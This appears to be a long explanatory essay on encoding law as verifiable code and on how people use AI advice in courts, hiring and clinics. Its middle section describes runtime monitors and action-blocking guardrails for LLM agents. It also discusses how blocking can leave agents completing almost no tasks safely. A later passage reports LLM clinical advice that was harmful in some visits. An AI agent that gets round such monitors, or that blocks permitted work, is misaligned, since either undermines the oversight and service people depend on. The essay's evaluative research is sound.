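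Part of this difference comes from the instructions, since the researchers asked one group to be literal. But a literal reading still leaves the programmer with choices. In an invented example, the car records its speed once a second and is above the limit for 480 readings, which fall into four separate stretches. It exceeds the limit by more than 5 miles per hour in only one of them.

| Rule in the program | Tickets |
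|---|---|
| One for each reading above the limit | 480 |
| The same, with ten readings a second | 4,800 |
| One for each unbroken stretch above the limit | 4 |
| One for each stretch more than 5 mph above the limit | 1 |

An engineer could prove that each program follows its own rule. The first three rules are literal interpretations of the speed limit, yet under the first, the number of offences depends on how often the sensor takes a reading. An officer with a speed gun rarely has to think about this, because the officer stops the car once. According to Ars Technica, most officers also allow 5 to 10 miles per hour over the limit before they consider a ticket, and the fourth rule includes a similar tolerance. When asked whether they would want their own systems to monitor their driving, the students overwhelmingly said no.

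The researchers concluded that human bias enters when someone drafts the code. The program then treats all drivers alike, but according to one programmer's reading of the law. They thought a legislature or police force could limit the variation between programmers' readings by drafting a specification and testing it rigorously. This supports the case for formal specifications, although whoever drafts them still has to interpret the law.

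A later article, *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), explains why the problem extends beyond speeding. Legislators often assume, without writing it down, that the police will be lenient and will miss many offences. A program needs all such decisions in advance. Some are easy to write down, such as the grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds that red-light cameras often allow. Listing every emergency that should excuse a driver is harder. Hartzog and colleagues accept that automation brings consistency and can reduce biased enforcement. They propose that anyone who automates one stage, such as detection, should deliberately keep human judgement in another, such as the decision to punish.

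### Tax and benefit rules as code

Attempts to write tax and benefit law as code have gone better. The French tax authority has to calculate what each taxpayer owes from a tax code of about 3,500 pages. *Programming Languages and Law*, a research agenda from 2022, describes the fragile system it uses, which is written in M, the authority's own programming language from 1990. Researchers working with the authority reconstructed the exact meaning of programs in M and designed a cleaner successor. They also wrote a compiler for both languages, which translates code into a form a computer can run. They are using the compiler to find errors, and they eventually want to prove that the implementation of the tax law is correct. *Programming Languages and Law* argues that the successor language also gives people new ways to understand and debate the law.

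*Catala* (2021) presents a programming language designed for statutes, which often state a general rule in one place and exceptions in another. Suppose, with an invented benefit, that one article pays 100 euros a month for every child under 20. A second article excludes children who earn more than 1,000 euros a month, and a third restores the payment for apprentices. In an ordinary language, a programmer might merge these into a single condition:

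under 20 and (earns at most 1,000 euros or is an apprentice)

If parliament amends the third article, someone has to find this condition and take it apart. Catala uses a logic of defaults and priorities, so the programmer can write a rule, an exception and an exception to the exception. A lawyer can then compare each piece of code with the article it came from.

Catala's developers used it to express complex sections of the U.S. Internal Revenue Code and the calculation of French family benefits, and their evaluation included user studies. They also proved that their method of translating Catala into a simpler language is correct. This is a success for formal methods because it protects claimants from a class of programming mistakes. The proof covers only the steps after someone has written the Catala text, so lawyers still have to validate that the text reads the statute correctly.

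These rules suit code because legislators wrote them as calculations. A speed limit also contains a number, but nobody had written down how to count offences or how much speeding to tolerate, so a number in a rule doesn't reliably show that the rule is ready to code. *Catala* claims to handle only the computational parts of the law. An official still has to decide whether a child lives with the claimant, and if that decision is wrong, the verified program will calculate the wrong benefit.

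### Language models as translators

Writing specifications by hand takes experts' time, so researchers have tried using language models to write them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing rules for agents. In an agent, a language model chooses a series of actions, such as looking up a customer and then issuing a refund.

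One reported test used a benchmark called Planetarium, in which a model translates ordinary descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, produced grammatically valid text in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. About 713 of every 1,000 GPT-4o translations would therefore pass a grammar check but be wrong. The best model with extra training for the task got the meaning right in 34.2% of cases.

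A wrong specification can look entirely reasonable. Suppose a welfare office's rule is that a caseworker must sign before a payment stops. A translator might write either of these:

- At no time has a payment stopped without an earlier signature.
- Whenever a payment stops, a signature follows at some point.

Both are precise enough for a verifier to check. But the second would allow the office to stop a payment in March and get the signature in June. The verifier would report no violation, which, as Dantas and colleagues point out, gives false assurance.

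Newer models may translate much better than GPT-4o. Asking the user to clarify also seems to help. The review reports that 44.4% to 86.11% of translations into temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events, were correct, depending on how the tool resolved ambiguities. One such tool, NL2Spec, asks users what they meant. This is consistent with the speeding experiment, in which the rule lacked some of the information the programmers needed.

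The planning problems differ greatly from benefit law, so the 24.8% figure does not estimate how often a model would misread a welfare statute. Dantas and colleagues found no study that extracted formal specifications at scale from regulations such as privacy or health-data rules. Until someone does this and lawyers check the results, an office cannot know whether its rules are easier or harder to translate than the planning problems.

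Some useful rules are simple enough to avoid most of the difficulty. AgentProof, a tool in the review, checks an agent's planned workflow before anyone runs it. One of the properties it checks is a requirement for human approval, much like the gate in front of benefit payments described earlier. Of 18 workflows, 55% failed this requirement. Their developers could fix the fault before anyone was harmed, but the method works only if they specify all possible steps in advance, and many agents choose their steps as they go.

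### Safe actions and safe tasks

Agents that choose their steps as they go need monitoring while they work. One monitor, ProbGuard, uses earlier runs to estimate the probability that a situation will end in a violation, and warns when the risk is high. In a test with simulated household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, leaving about 35% of it, and the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks.

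Blocking more actions does not always give a better result. In 2026, Sah and colleagues tested a system that blocks unsafe actions by agents handling transactions for simulated users under written policies. According to Dantas and colleagues, it stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. The second figure is the safe success rate:

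safe success rate = tasks completed correctly with no violation / all tasks

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent attempts ten unsafe actions in each of 100 tasks, and the monitor blocks 940 of the 1,000. If the monitor has the same independent chance of blocking each action, the probability that it blocks all ten in a task is 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%. About 46 tasks therefore contain at least one violation. The other 54 are safe, but the agent may still fail to do what the customer asked. If it completes only four of them correctly, the safe success rate across all 100 tasks is 4%.

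A better monitor would hardly help in this example. If it blocked every unsafe action and the agent still finished the same proportion of violation-free tasks, the rate would rise only to about 7%. A monitor that blocked every action would prevent all violations, but the agent would complete no tasks, like the bail program that never recommends release. An agent that avoids violations but doesn't process a benefit claim has still failed the person waiting for the payment.

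The agent can do better if it has a permitted way to continue. A system called Agent-C replaces a forbidden action with an allowed one instead of only blocking it. With GPT-5, it raised compliance from 83.7% to 100%, and its measure of task performance rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The Agent-C results do not include a safe success rate, so they cannot be compared directly with those of the blocking system. Dantas and colleagues advise anyone who uses such safeguards to measure that rate.

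### How far to trust these figures

Dantas and colleagues graded the evidence for nine main claims with GRADE, a scale from medical research that runs from High to Very Low. They rated two claims Moderate and seven Very Low, a rating that means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. Here are five of the nine.

| Claim | Certainty |
|---|---|
| None of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark | Moderate |
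| Models write grammatically valid temporal logic over 90% of the time | Moderate |
| 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language have the right meaning | Very Low |
| Blocking unsafe actions lowers the safe success rate | Very Low |
| ProbGuard warns of driving violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms | Very Low |

The 65.37% figure has no rating of its own, but it comes from the same ProbGuard study as the last claim. Even these ratings may be too high, because the reviewers started every claim at High, whereas under GRADE, observational studies normally start at Low. One person did the main selection of studies, and a later check found ten relevant papers that the search had missed.

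The result on blocked actions comes from one study of two models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and no one has repeated it. Two other benchmarks showed similar gaps between avoiding violations and completing tasks, although in one, an agent designed for safety narrowed the gap considerably. A buyer can reasonably conclude that the share of blocked actions is a poor measure of safety, but not that a different agent in a benefits office would produce the same 5%.

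### Who writes the specification

Dantas and colleagues argue that whoever writes an agent's specification decides what the agent may do. A specification based on company policy may protect the company in ways that harm its users, and one based on regulations may be out of date. They recommend public libraries of specifications that record who wrote each version.

The speeding experiment shows how easily this power can end up with people who never asked for it. Students decided how many offences a driver had committed, a question no legislator had voted on. In a welfare office, a contractor might have to choose whether paying someone two euros too much counts as an overpayment. A proof would then guarantee that the office applies the contractor's choice to every claim.

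A defender of formal specifications can reply that officials have always made such choices, and that people can contest a written rule more easily than an unwritten habit. Speeding tickets in Florida support this reply. According to EconoFact, an online publication on economic policy, the fine there rises by about $75 once a driver is 10 miles per hour over the limit, and officers often write down a lower speed as a favour. Over 30% of the drivers the Florida Highway Patrol stops get a ticket for exactly 9 miles per hour over, while fewer than 1% of tickets are for 8 or 10.

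A driver who pays the full fine cannot point to a rule that promised the discount, and may not know that other drivers get it. The pattern became visible only through administrative traffic records. If a program applied the discount, its conditions would be in the code, and a lawyer could ask why a client did not qualify. But writing the habit down might also end it, since few legislatures would openly vote for a rule requiring officers to record a false speed.

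A bail formula can leave out considerations that judges used to weigh. Ngozi Okidegbe, a law professor whose work Beyer describes, points out that bail judges have historically used their discretion to presume in favour of releasing a woman who is the main carer of a young child. Okidegbe argues that current pretrial algorithms do not account for such harms of detention. If the court publishes the formula, a defence lawyer can show that it has no field for children, which is easier than proving that a judge has ignored a custom. But until the formula changes, a judge who relies on the score may detain mothers whom an earlier judge would have released.

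So the reply holds only if the office publishes the rule in a form that the people affected or their advisers can read, and somebody has the power to change it. *Catala* promises that citizens and advocacy groups will be able to examine the law's calculations. A count of successful challenges before and after an office adopts such code would show how much that helps. People also need time to object. Hartzog and colleagues note that an automated system can produce accusations with almost no effort, while each accused person has to spend time answering. The driver in the experiment would have had 498 tickets to contest after one commute.

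Okidegbe proposes that local commissions, with members from the affected communities, study the adoption and use of pretrial algorithms. Such a commission could adapt the West Point experiment at little cost. It could ask several teams to write the same rule as code independently, run their programs on the same past cases, and examine the cases where the results differ. Some differences will come from programming errors. The rest will come from choices the written rule leaves open, which the commission could ask the legislature or the court to make before anyone starts on a proof.

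## Experiments with judges, clinicians and recruiters who use AI advice

The output of a verified program in a court or clinic usually goes to a person, who then decides. To learn how people use this advice, researchers can randomly choose which cases come with it and compare the decisions.

### Good advice and bad advice

When the advice and the decision are both yes or no, four combinations are possible. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), an experiment that compared West Point cadets with the general public, labels them as follows.

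| | Person follows it | Person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| Incorrect advice | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

*Computer Says No* (2021) describes automation bias as accepting incorrect advice without questioning it or looking for more information. It also covers clinicians who overlook a problem because the tool raised no alert. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) points out the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people follow the advice too little.

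Both break the inference from a model's accuracy to the quality of decisions. Suppose that a program is right in a share q of cases, and that its user follows correct advice at a rate f and rejects incorrect advice at a rate r. Then

share of right decisions = q × f + (1 − q) × r

A caseworker who is right in 80% of cases on her own can do slightly worse with advice from a program that is right in 90%. If she follows 85% of the correct advice and rejects 30% of the incorrect advice, she is right in 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 79.5% of cases. Tests and proofs can establish the program's accuracy, but how often she follows correct advice and rejects incorrect advice depends on her.

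In the West Point experiment, members of the public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The cadets' training and experience may have made them less likely to follow incorrect advice, but did not seem to make them much more likely to follow correct advice. A course that only warns staff against trusting computers could therefore do nothing to reduce the more common mistake of rejecting correct advice.

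Selective adherence means following advice for some kinds of people or cases and ignoring it for others, for instance by following it when it agrees with a stereotype. It can undo a fairness guarantee even when people follow advice sensibly on average. In the earlier bail example, the tool recommended release equally often in two groups, but judges rejected its recommendations more often in one of them.

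### A better model and worse decisions

Even a sensible user can make worse decisions after an AI model is upgraded. Suppose a clinician sees 800 ordinary cases and 200 unusual ones, and would be right in 80% of each on her own. The old model is right in 95% of ordinary cases but only 50% of unusual ones. She knows this, so she accepts its advice in ordinary cases and decides the unusual ones herself. The new model is right in 90% of both kinds, and she accepts its advice in every case. Her correct decisions fall from 920 to 900.

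| | Ordinary cases right | Unusual cases right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model alone | 760 | 100 | 860 |
| New model alone | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Clinician with old model | 760 | 160 | 920 |
| Clinician with new model | 720 | 180 | 900 |

The model now gets 40 more cases right, but the clinician and model together get 20 fewer. If she kept deciding the unusual cases herself out of habit, their total would fall further, to 880. They do worse together because the new model's mistakes are spread across cases that look alike to her, instead of being concentrated where she could catch them, as the old model's were.

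*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) argues that predictable performance can be worth a small loss of accuracy. It proposes training a model to maximise the expected result of the person and the AI together, taking into account the person's skill and how serious mistakes would be. In experiments on real datasets from high-stakes settings, the most accurate model did not always produce the best team. This technical remedy is promising, but it relies on a domain assumption about when users will accept advice, and somebody has to test that assumption with the people who will use the tool.

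### A risk score in Dane County

The best evidence from a courtroom comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, and concerns the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses an arrested person's criminal history, current charge and age to score their risk of missing court and their risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also has a warning flag for violent crime. A second formula combines these results with local policy to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which means release without payment.

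From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the county provided the PSA and its recommendation in a randomly chosen half of first hearings. A commissioner, who is a judicial officer, made every decision. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results after a two-year follow-up. The advice changed decisions modestly. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. Most of the drop in signature bonds was matched by a rise in bail of $500 or less.

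These changes had no detectable effect on outcomes. People committed new crimes in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Griffin and colleagues also found no significant change in violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail before the case ended or measures of racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations and call both uncertain. The PSA may not have separated high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, where people with very different scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail itself may also have had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave after a signature bond but not after, for example, a small cash bail, and that the rest would act the same way after either. If so, even a perfect score could have improved the outcome for only about 50 people in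 every 1,000. The score's usefulness depended on a domain assumption about how defendants behave, which no proof about the formula could have established.

With the PSA, more people with a score of 5 had to find money for bail, but crime in the county did not measurably fall. The summary's conclusion that the PSA did no harm is true only of the outcomes it measured.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses interim data from the same trial to compare the judge's mistakes with and without the score. A court cannot count needless cash bail decisions from its own files. Random assignment still leaves the total unknown, but it lets the court measure how the total changes when the judge has the score. Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 hearings. Without the score, the judge gives signature bonds to 500 people who then stay out of trouble,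 and with it, to 480. The two halves should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released, so the judge must have required cash bail from about 20 more of them when the score was available.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed 1,891 cases, about 40% of the trial, and found no significant change in the judge's rate of mistakes when the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 70% of cases without seeing it and 76% with it. When they differed, the PSA was usually harsher. Automatically following its recommendations would have led to significantly more needless cash bail, especially for non-white people. Llama 3, an open language model, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts.

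This supports keeping a judge, but how strongly it does so depends on the weight given to each kind of mistake. For missed hearings, the judge alone did clearly better than the PSA alone if one needless cash bail counts at least 1.63 times as heavily as one wrongly granted signature bond. For violent crime, that threshold was 0.35 times. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the PSA alone was clearly better. They present these interim results to illustrate their method, so the final report is a better guide to the full trial.

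The first analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found suggestive evidence of selective adherence. When the PSA was available, decisions seemed to become more lenient for women regardless of their risk, and stricter for men it rated as risky. The PSA does not use gender, so a proof that it ignores gender would have been correct even if introducing it widened the gap between men and women.

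In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed research on such tools and concluded that they have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Dane County began providing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody in January 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*), four years before the final results of its own experiment.

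### Recruiters and biased recommendations

Judges in Wisconsin often disregarded their tool, but participants in a University of Washington hiring experiment followed theirs closely. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1,526 screening tasks completed by 528 people recruited online in the United States. In each task, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male applicants for interview. Two applicants were white, two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The researchers had checked that the four qualified applicants' work histories were of similar quality, and they used names and club memberships to signal race.

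Participants first completed the task without advice. In three further tasks, a simulated AI system made recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias was based on how three real language models had ranked résumés. In the severe version, the system recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. The favoured group was randomly assigned for each participant and type of job.

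The analysis left out tasks in which a participant picked the unqualified applicant, so every remaining choice consisted of two applicants from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often participants chose both white applicants for well-paid jobs, from which the selection rates can be calculated.

| Recommendations | Chose both white applicants | White selection rate | Non-white selection rate | Impact ratio |
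|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 74.7% | 75.4% | 0.99 |
| Moderate bias towards white applicants | 75.0% | 87.5% | 62.5% | 0.71 |
| Only white applicants | 90.4% | 95.2% | 54.8% | 0.58 |

Without advice, participants' choices easily satisfied the four-fifths rule, but even moderately biased advice took them below it. The ratio of selection rates could not fall below 0.5, because participants had to choose at least one applicant from each racial group. When the system recommended only non-white applicants, participants chose both white applicants just 9.3% of the time. They followed the advice whichever group it favoured, so their own prejudices cannot explain the result.

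Even participants who called the system's recommendations poor were 44.6% less likely to favour white applicants for well-paid jobs when it recommended only non-white ones. When participants took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before the screening, their choices shifted by about 13% towards applicants who did not fit the stereotype. But no individual comparison behind that shift was statistically significant, so employers should not rely on such tests as a remedy.

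Employers often rely on a human reviewer to catch biased recommendations, and some laws require one. This experiment is a serious warning to those employers, although its participants were not recruiters and would not have to justify their choices. *Computer Says No* notes that people who feel accountable examine decisions more thoroughly, which reduces automation bias. The applicants were also equally qualified, so participants, who had four minutes, lost nothing by using the recommendation as a tie-breaker. A recruiter might well resist if the system passed over an obviously better candidate. But many applicants for a real job are close in quality, and if the tie-breakers all favour the same group, the result is discrimination.

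*Resume-ing Control* (2026) examines how recruiters perceive, and misperceive, their own agency when they use generative AI.

### Reading scans

Developers often try to keep users from blindly accepting AI advice by adding an explanation, such as a coloured overlay on the parts of an image that influenced the program. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test with 35 neurosurgeons, who read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI prediction, and then with an overlay as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the overlay raised it only to 88.5%, a gain that was not statistically significant. Because the conditions came in a fixed order, practice may account for part of the first improvement. Average accuracy does not show whether the overlay helped the surgeons notice wrong predictions, which is its main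 purpose as a safeguard.

AI advice has had its strongest success in breast screening. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women in Sweden's public programme to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software scored each examination. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also supported the radiologists' decisions.

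In an early safety analysis of cancer screening in 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and false positives were 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a larger difference in later results, with 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, while radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

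Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused illness, so the trial also counted interval cancers, which appear between screenings. In the latest results, their rate was 12% lower with AI. This reduction was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show only that the rate was no worse. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, was 6.7% higher with AI, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was useful.

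The MASAI trial tested software and radiologists working together. At least one radiologist read every examination, and the software's score determined whether a second one did too. The trial can't distinguish the effect of this division of labour from the effect of the advice on screen, but a hospital that copies the whole arrangement doesn't need that distinction.

Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, used a different safeguard against automation bias. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI result, so they could not defer to it. A high AI score sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. The three readings together performed better than the conventional method.

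### Getting clinicians to use the advice

The effect of a tool can depend heavily on how managers introduce it, as it did at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the network's use of AI Consult, which sends a clinician's notes to the language model GPT-4o at each main step of a visit. AI Consult returns green for no concern, yellow for optional advice or red for a serious problem. Clinicians must acknowledge a red warning but don't have to act on it.

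Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The study covered almost 40,000 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much lower the error rate was in the group with AI, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of error | First month | After active coaching began |
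|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Investigations | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

In the first month, the tool may have had no effect on diagnosis and treatment. Penda found out why by running it invisibly for the clinicians who didn't have it and recording the warnings they would have received. At the start, between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved. Clinicians with the tool often missed or ignored its warnings, and Penda's reviewers considered most of those warnings sound.

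Managers then appointed respected colleagues at each clinic to coach the others. They told clinicians how often each left red warnings unresolved compared with their peers, and publicly recognised those who used the tool well. The rate of unresolved warnings fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

The improvement did not come from the underlying model. Coaching may explain only part of it, because during the first month Penda also adjusted the tool's instructions and thresholds and made it respond faster. The coaching was not assigned at random, and the intervals for the two periods overlap. Still, testing GPT-4o alone could not have shown that clinicians were ignoring its warnings, or that some warnings arrived too late to use.

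Treatment errors remained common with AI Consult. The published figures imply that they fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%. The physicians found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits that ended with a green result for treatment, so a clinician who took green as proof of safety would often be wrong. The physicians agreed only moderately with each other, and they judged written notes. Because AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, part of the improvement may be in the record instead of the care.

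The effect on patients is less clear. Eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. This difference was not statistically significant, and Penda had answers for fewer than 40% of visits. OpenAI makes the model, and it also funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis. That is a reason to repeat the study independently, although the random assignment and blind ratings make the main result hard to dismiss.

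Ranking staff by unresolved warnings is also risky because it rewards clinicians for giving way to a warning whether or not the warning is correct. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a prospective study of language-model advice in 16 Kenyan clinics, where clinicians often followed harmful advice. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet it contained actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits, most often an unsuitable drug. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice fully or partly in 59% of those visits, or about 46 of every 1,000 visits overall. A follow-up review found that no patient was harmed as a result.

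If both percentages refer to the same visits, the advice followed the guidelines but was still harmful in at least 6.8% of them. A verifier that checked advice against the guidelines would have passed this harmful advice.

### Rare harms, lasting effects and other places

Staff at Penda reported no case in which AI Consult's advice had injured a patient. By a standard statistical rule, if something never happens in n cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The AI group had 20,589 visits, so the advice could injure a patient in as many as one in about 6,900 visits, or about 58 of Penda's 400,000 visits a year. This limit holds only if staff noticed and reported every injury.

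Trials that last a few months also cannot show whether people lose skills. During Penda's 11-week trial, clinicians seemed to learn from the tool. The share of visits in which its first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and hardly changed in the other group. After five years, the clinicians using the tool might be better doctors, or they might struggle when the connection failed. If patients and regulators agreed, Penda could find out by switching the tool off for randomly chosen shifts and comparing the clinicians' work with their own earlier results.

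Learning can also distort an experiment. In Dane County, the same judge decided cases with and without the PSA. If the judge learned to weigh criminal records as the PSA does, decisions made without it would gradually come to resemble those made with it, and the measured effect would shrink. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments and define effects when people see an algorithm's advice repeatedly.

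Results may not hold in other places. MASAI could save so much reading time because Sweden usually has two radiologists read each mammogram. A country that uses one has no second reading to drop. Penda had its own electronic records, a quality team that could inspect more than 8,000 model responses a day, and managers with time to coach. Wisconsin has no commercial bail bond industry, so a cash bail of $500 may affect a defendant differently there than in a state where a bondsman would put up the money. Griffin and colleagues are running similar trials of the PSA elsewhere to see whether the Dane County explanations hold.

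Software can also change after a trial while the clinic stays the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 of the MASAI software with version 2.1, using records of Norwegian women. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. In MASAI, a second radiologist read the examinations that received the highest score. A hospital that installs the update therefore changes which women get a second reader, and would have to monitor its own recalls and missed cancers to know whether the trial's results still apply.

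## What happened when systems were observed in use

Hospitals, courts and schools have used some scoring programs for years. Their records show how the programs scored people, what staff did next and often how things turned out. Researchers who use these records have less control than those who run trials, but they can study far more people over a longer time, and they sometimes find faults that nobody had thought to test for.

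### Healthcare cost in place of health need

American health systems buy commercial programs to identify patients with complex needs, who then get extra help. One widely used program ranked patients by the predicted cost of their future care. Care for very ill people tends to cost more, and hospitals already record costs, so cost seemed a reasonable proxy for need.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The score therefore did not measure need equally well in both groups. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on their illnesses, and the program ranked them as if they needed less.

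Suppose, with invented numbers, that two patients have the same four chronic conditions. One sees specialists regularly and will cost $12,000 next year. The other struggles to get appointments and will cost $7,000. The hospital offers extra help to everyone predicted to cost more than $10,000. Even though the program predicts both costs exactly, only the first patient gets the extra help.

An engineer could have correctly proved that such a program predicts costs to within, say, 5% for every patient in a population model. In Zave and Jackson's terms, that property is the specification, S. The requirement, R, is that help goes to the sickest patients, and it follows only if the assumptions about the world, W, include that equally ill patients cost the same. Stanford HAI's *When Algorithmic Fairness Fixes Fail* says the program predicted costs without bias, and that the unfairness arose when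 a healthcare provider used those costs as a measure of need. The program could also have passed a test of calibration within groups if the testers compared its scores with costs.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the bias cut the number of Black patients identified for extra care by more than half. Without the bias, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those receiving that care, rather than 17.7%.

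Critics of technical assurance can fairly point out that outside researchers found this fault by looking at patients' health, which the program's specification left out. Defenders can reply that the obvious repair is technical. If engineers train the program to predict illness instead of cost, the two patients in the example get the same score, and no doctor or manager has to change how they work. The 46.5% figure was calculated for a ranking without the disparity, so it is closer to an upper limit on what a new label could achieve than a forecast, but it shows that the label can matter more than anything else in the program.

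Someone who knows how the hospital's records are produced still has to choose the new label. A count of recorded diagnoses would repeat part of the mistake, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer chances to be diagnosed. Blood test results measure illness more directly, but they exist only for people who had the test.

Another kind of technical repair, adjusting models to make their predictions fairer, would have failed here. Nigam Shah, a Stanford professor of medicine, and two graduate students trained models to predict outcomes such as deaths in hospital and readmissions within 30 days, then applied several standard methods of this kind. The methods brought the groups' error rates or predictions closer together, but Stanford HAI reports that they made the predictions less reliable. Shah doubts that correcting errors in an estimate will necessarily correct who gets the benefit.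 For example, the cost prediction for the patient who will cost $7,000 has no error to correct.

### A sepsis alarm in two versions

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health record software, released a program that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis and can alert staff. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Researchers at several of them then tested it on their own patients, a process called external validation.

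They usually reported the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and scores that rank every sepsis patient above everyone else give an AUC of 1. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, external validations of Epic's first version gave values from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

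One likely reason for the poor results is that the first version used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert that follows the order adds little. Epic released a second version in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version replaced the first version's fixed weights with a set of decision trees trained on local data.

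Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Andrew Wong had also led a 2021 validation of the first version. Staff saw alerts from the new version while the old one ran silently, so both scored the same patients. The table shows how the new version performed when its cut-off was set at each health system to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

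| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis whom it did not flag | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

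The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on these patients, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The new version did better on every measure at every site. In the cases it caught, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. Outside tests had exposed weaknesses in the product, and its maker then reduced them by changing the model and its data.

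Most alerts can be wrong even when a model's AUC is high. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI tools for the condition, recommends reporting sensitivity and the share of correct alerts at the cut-off clinicians would use. The Epic program recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off many alerts. Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to deal with or silence between 21 and 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. A hospital can suppress repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but not the proportion that are wrong.

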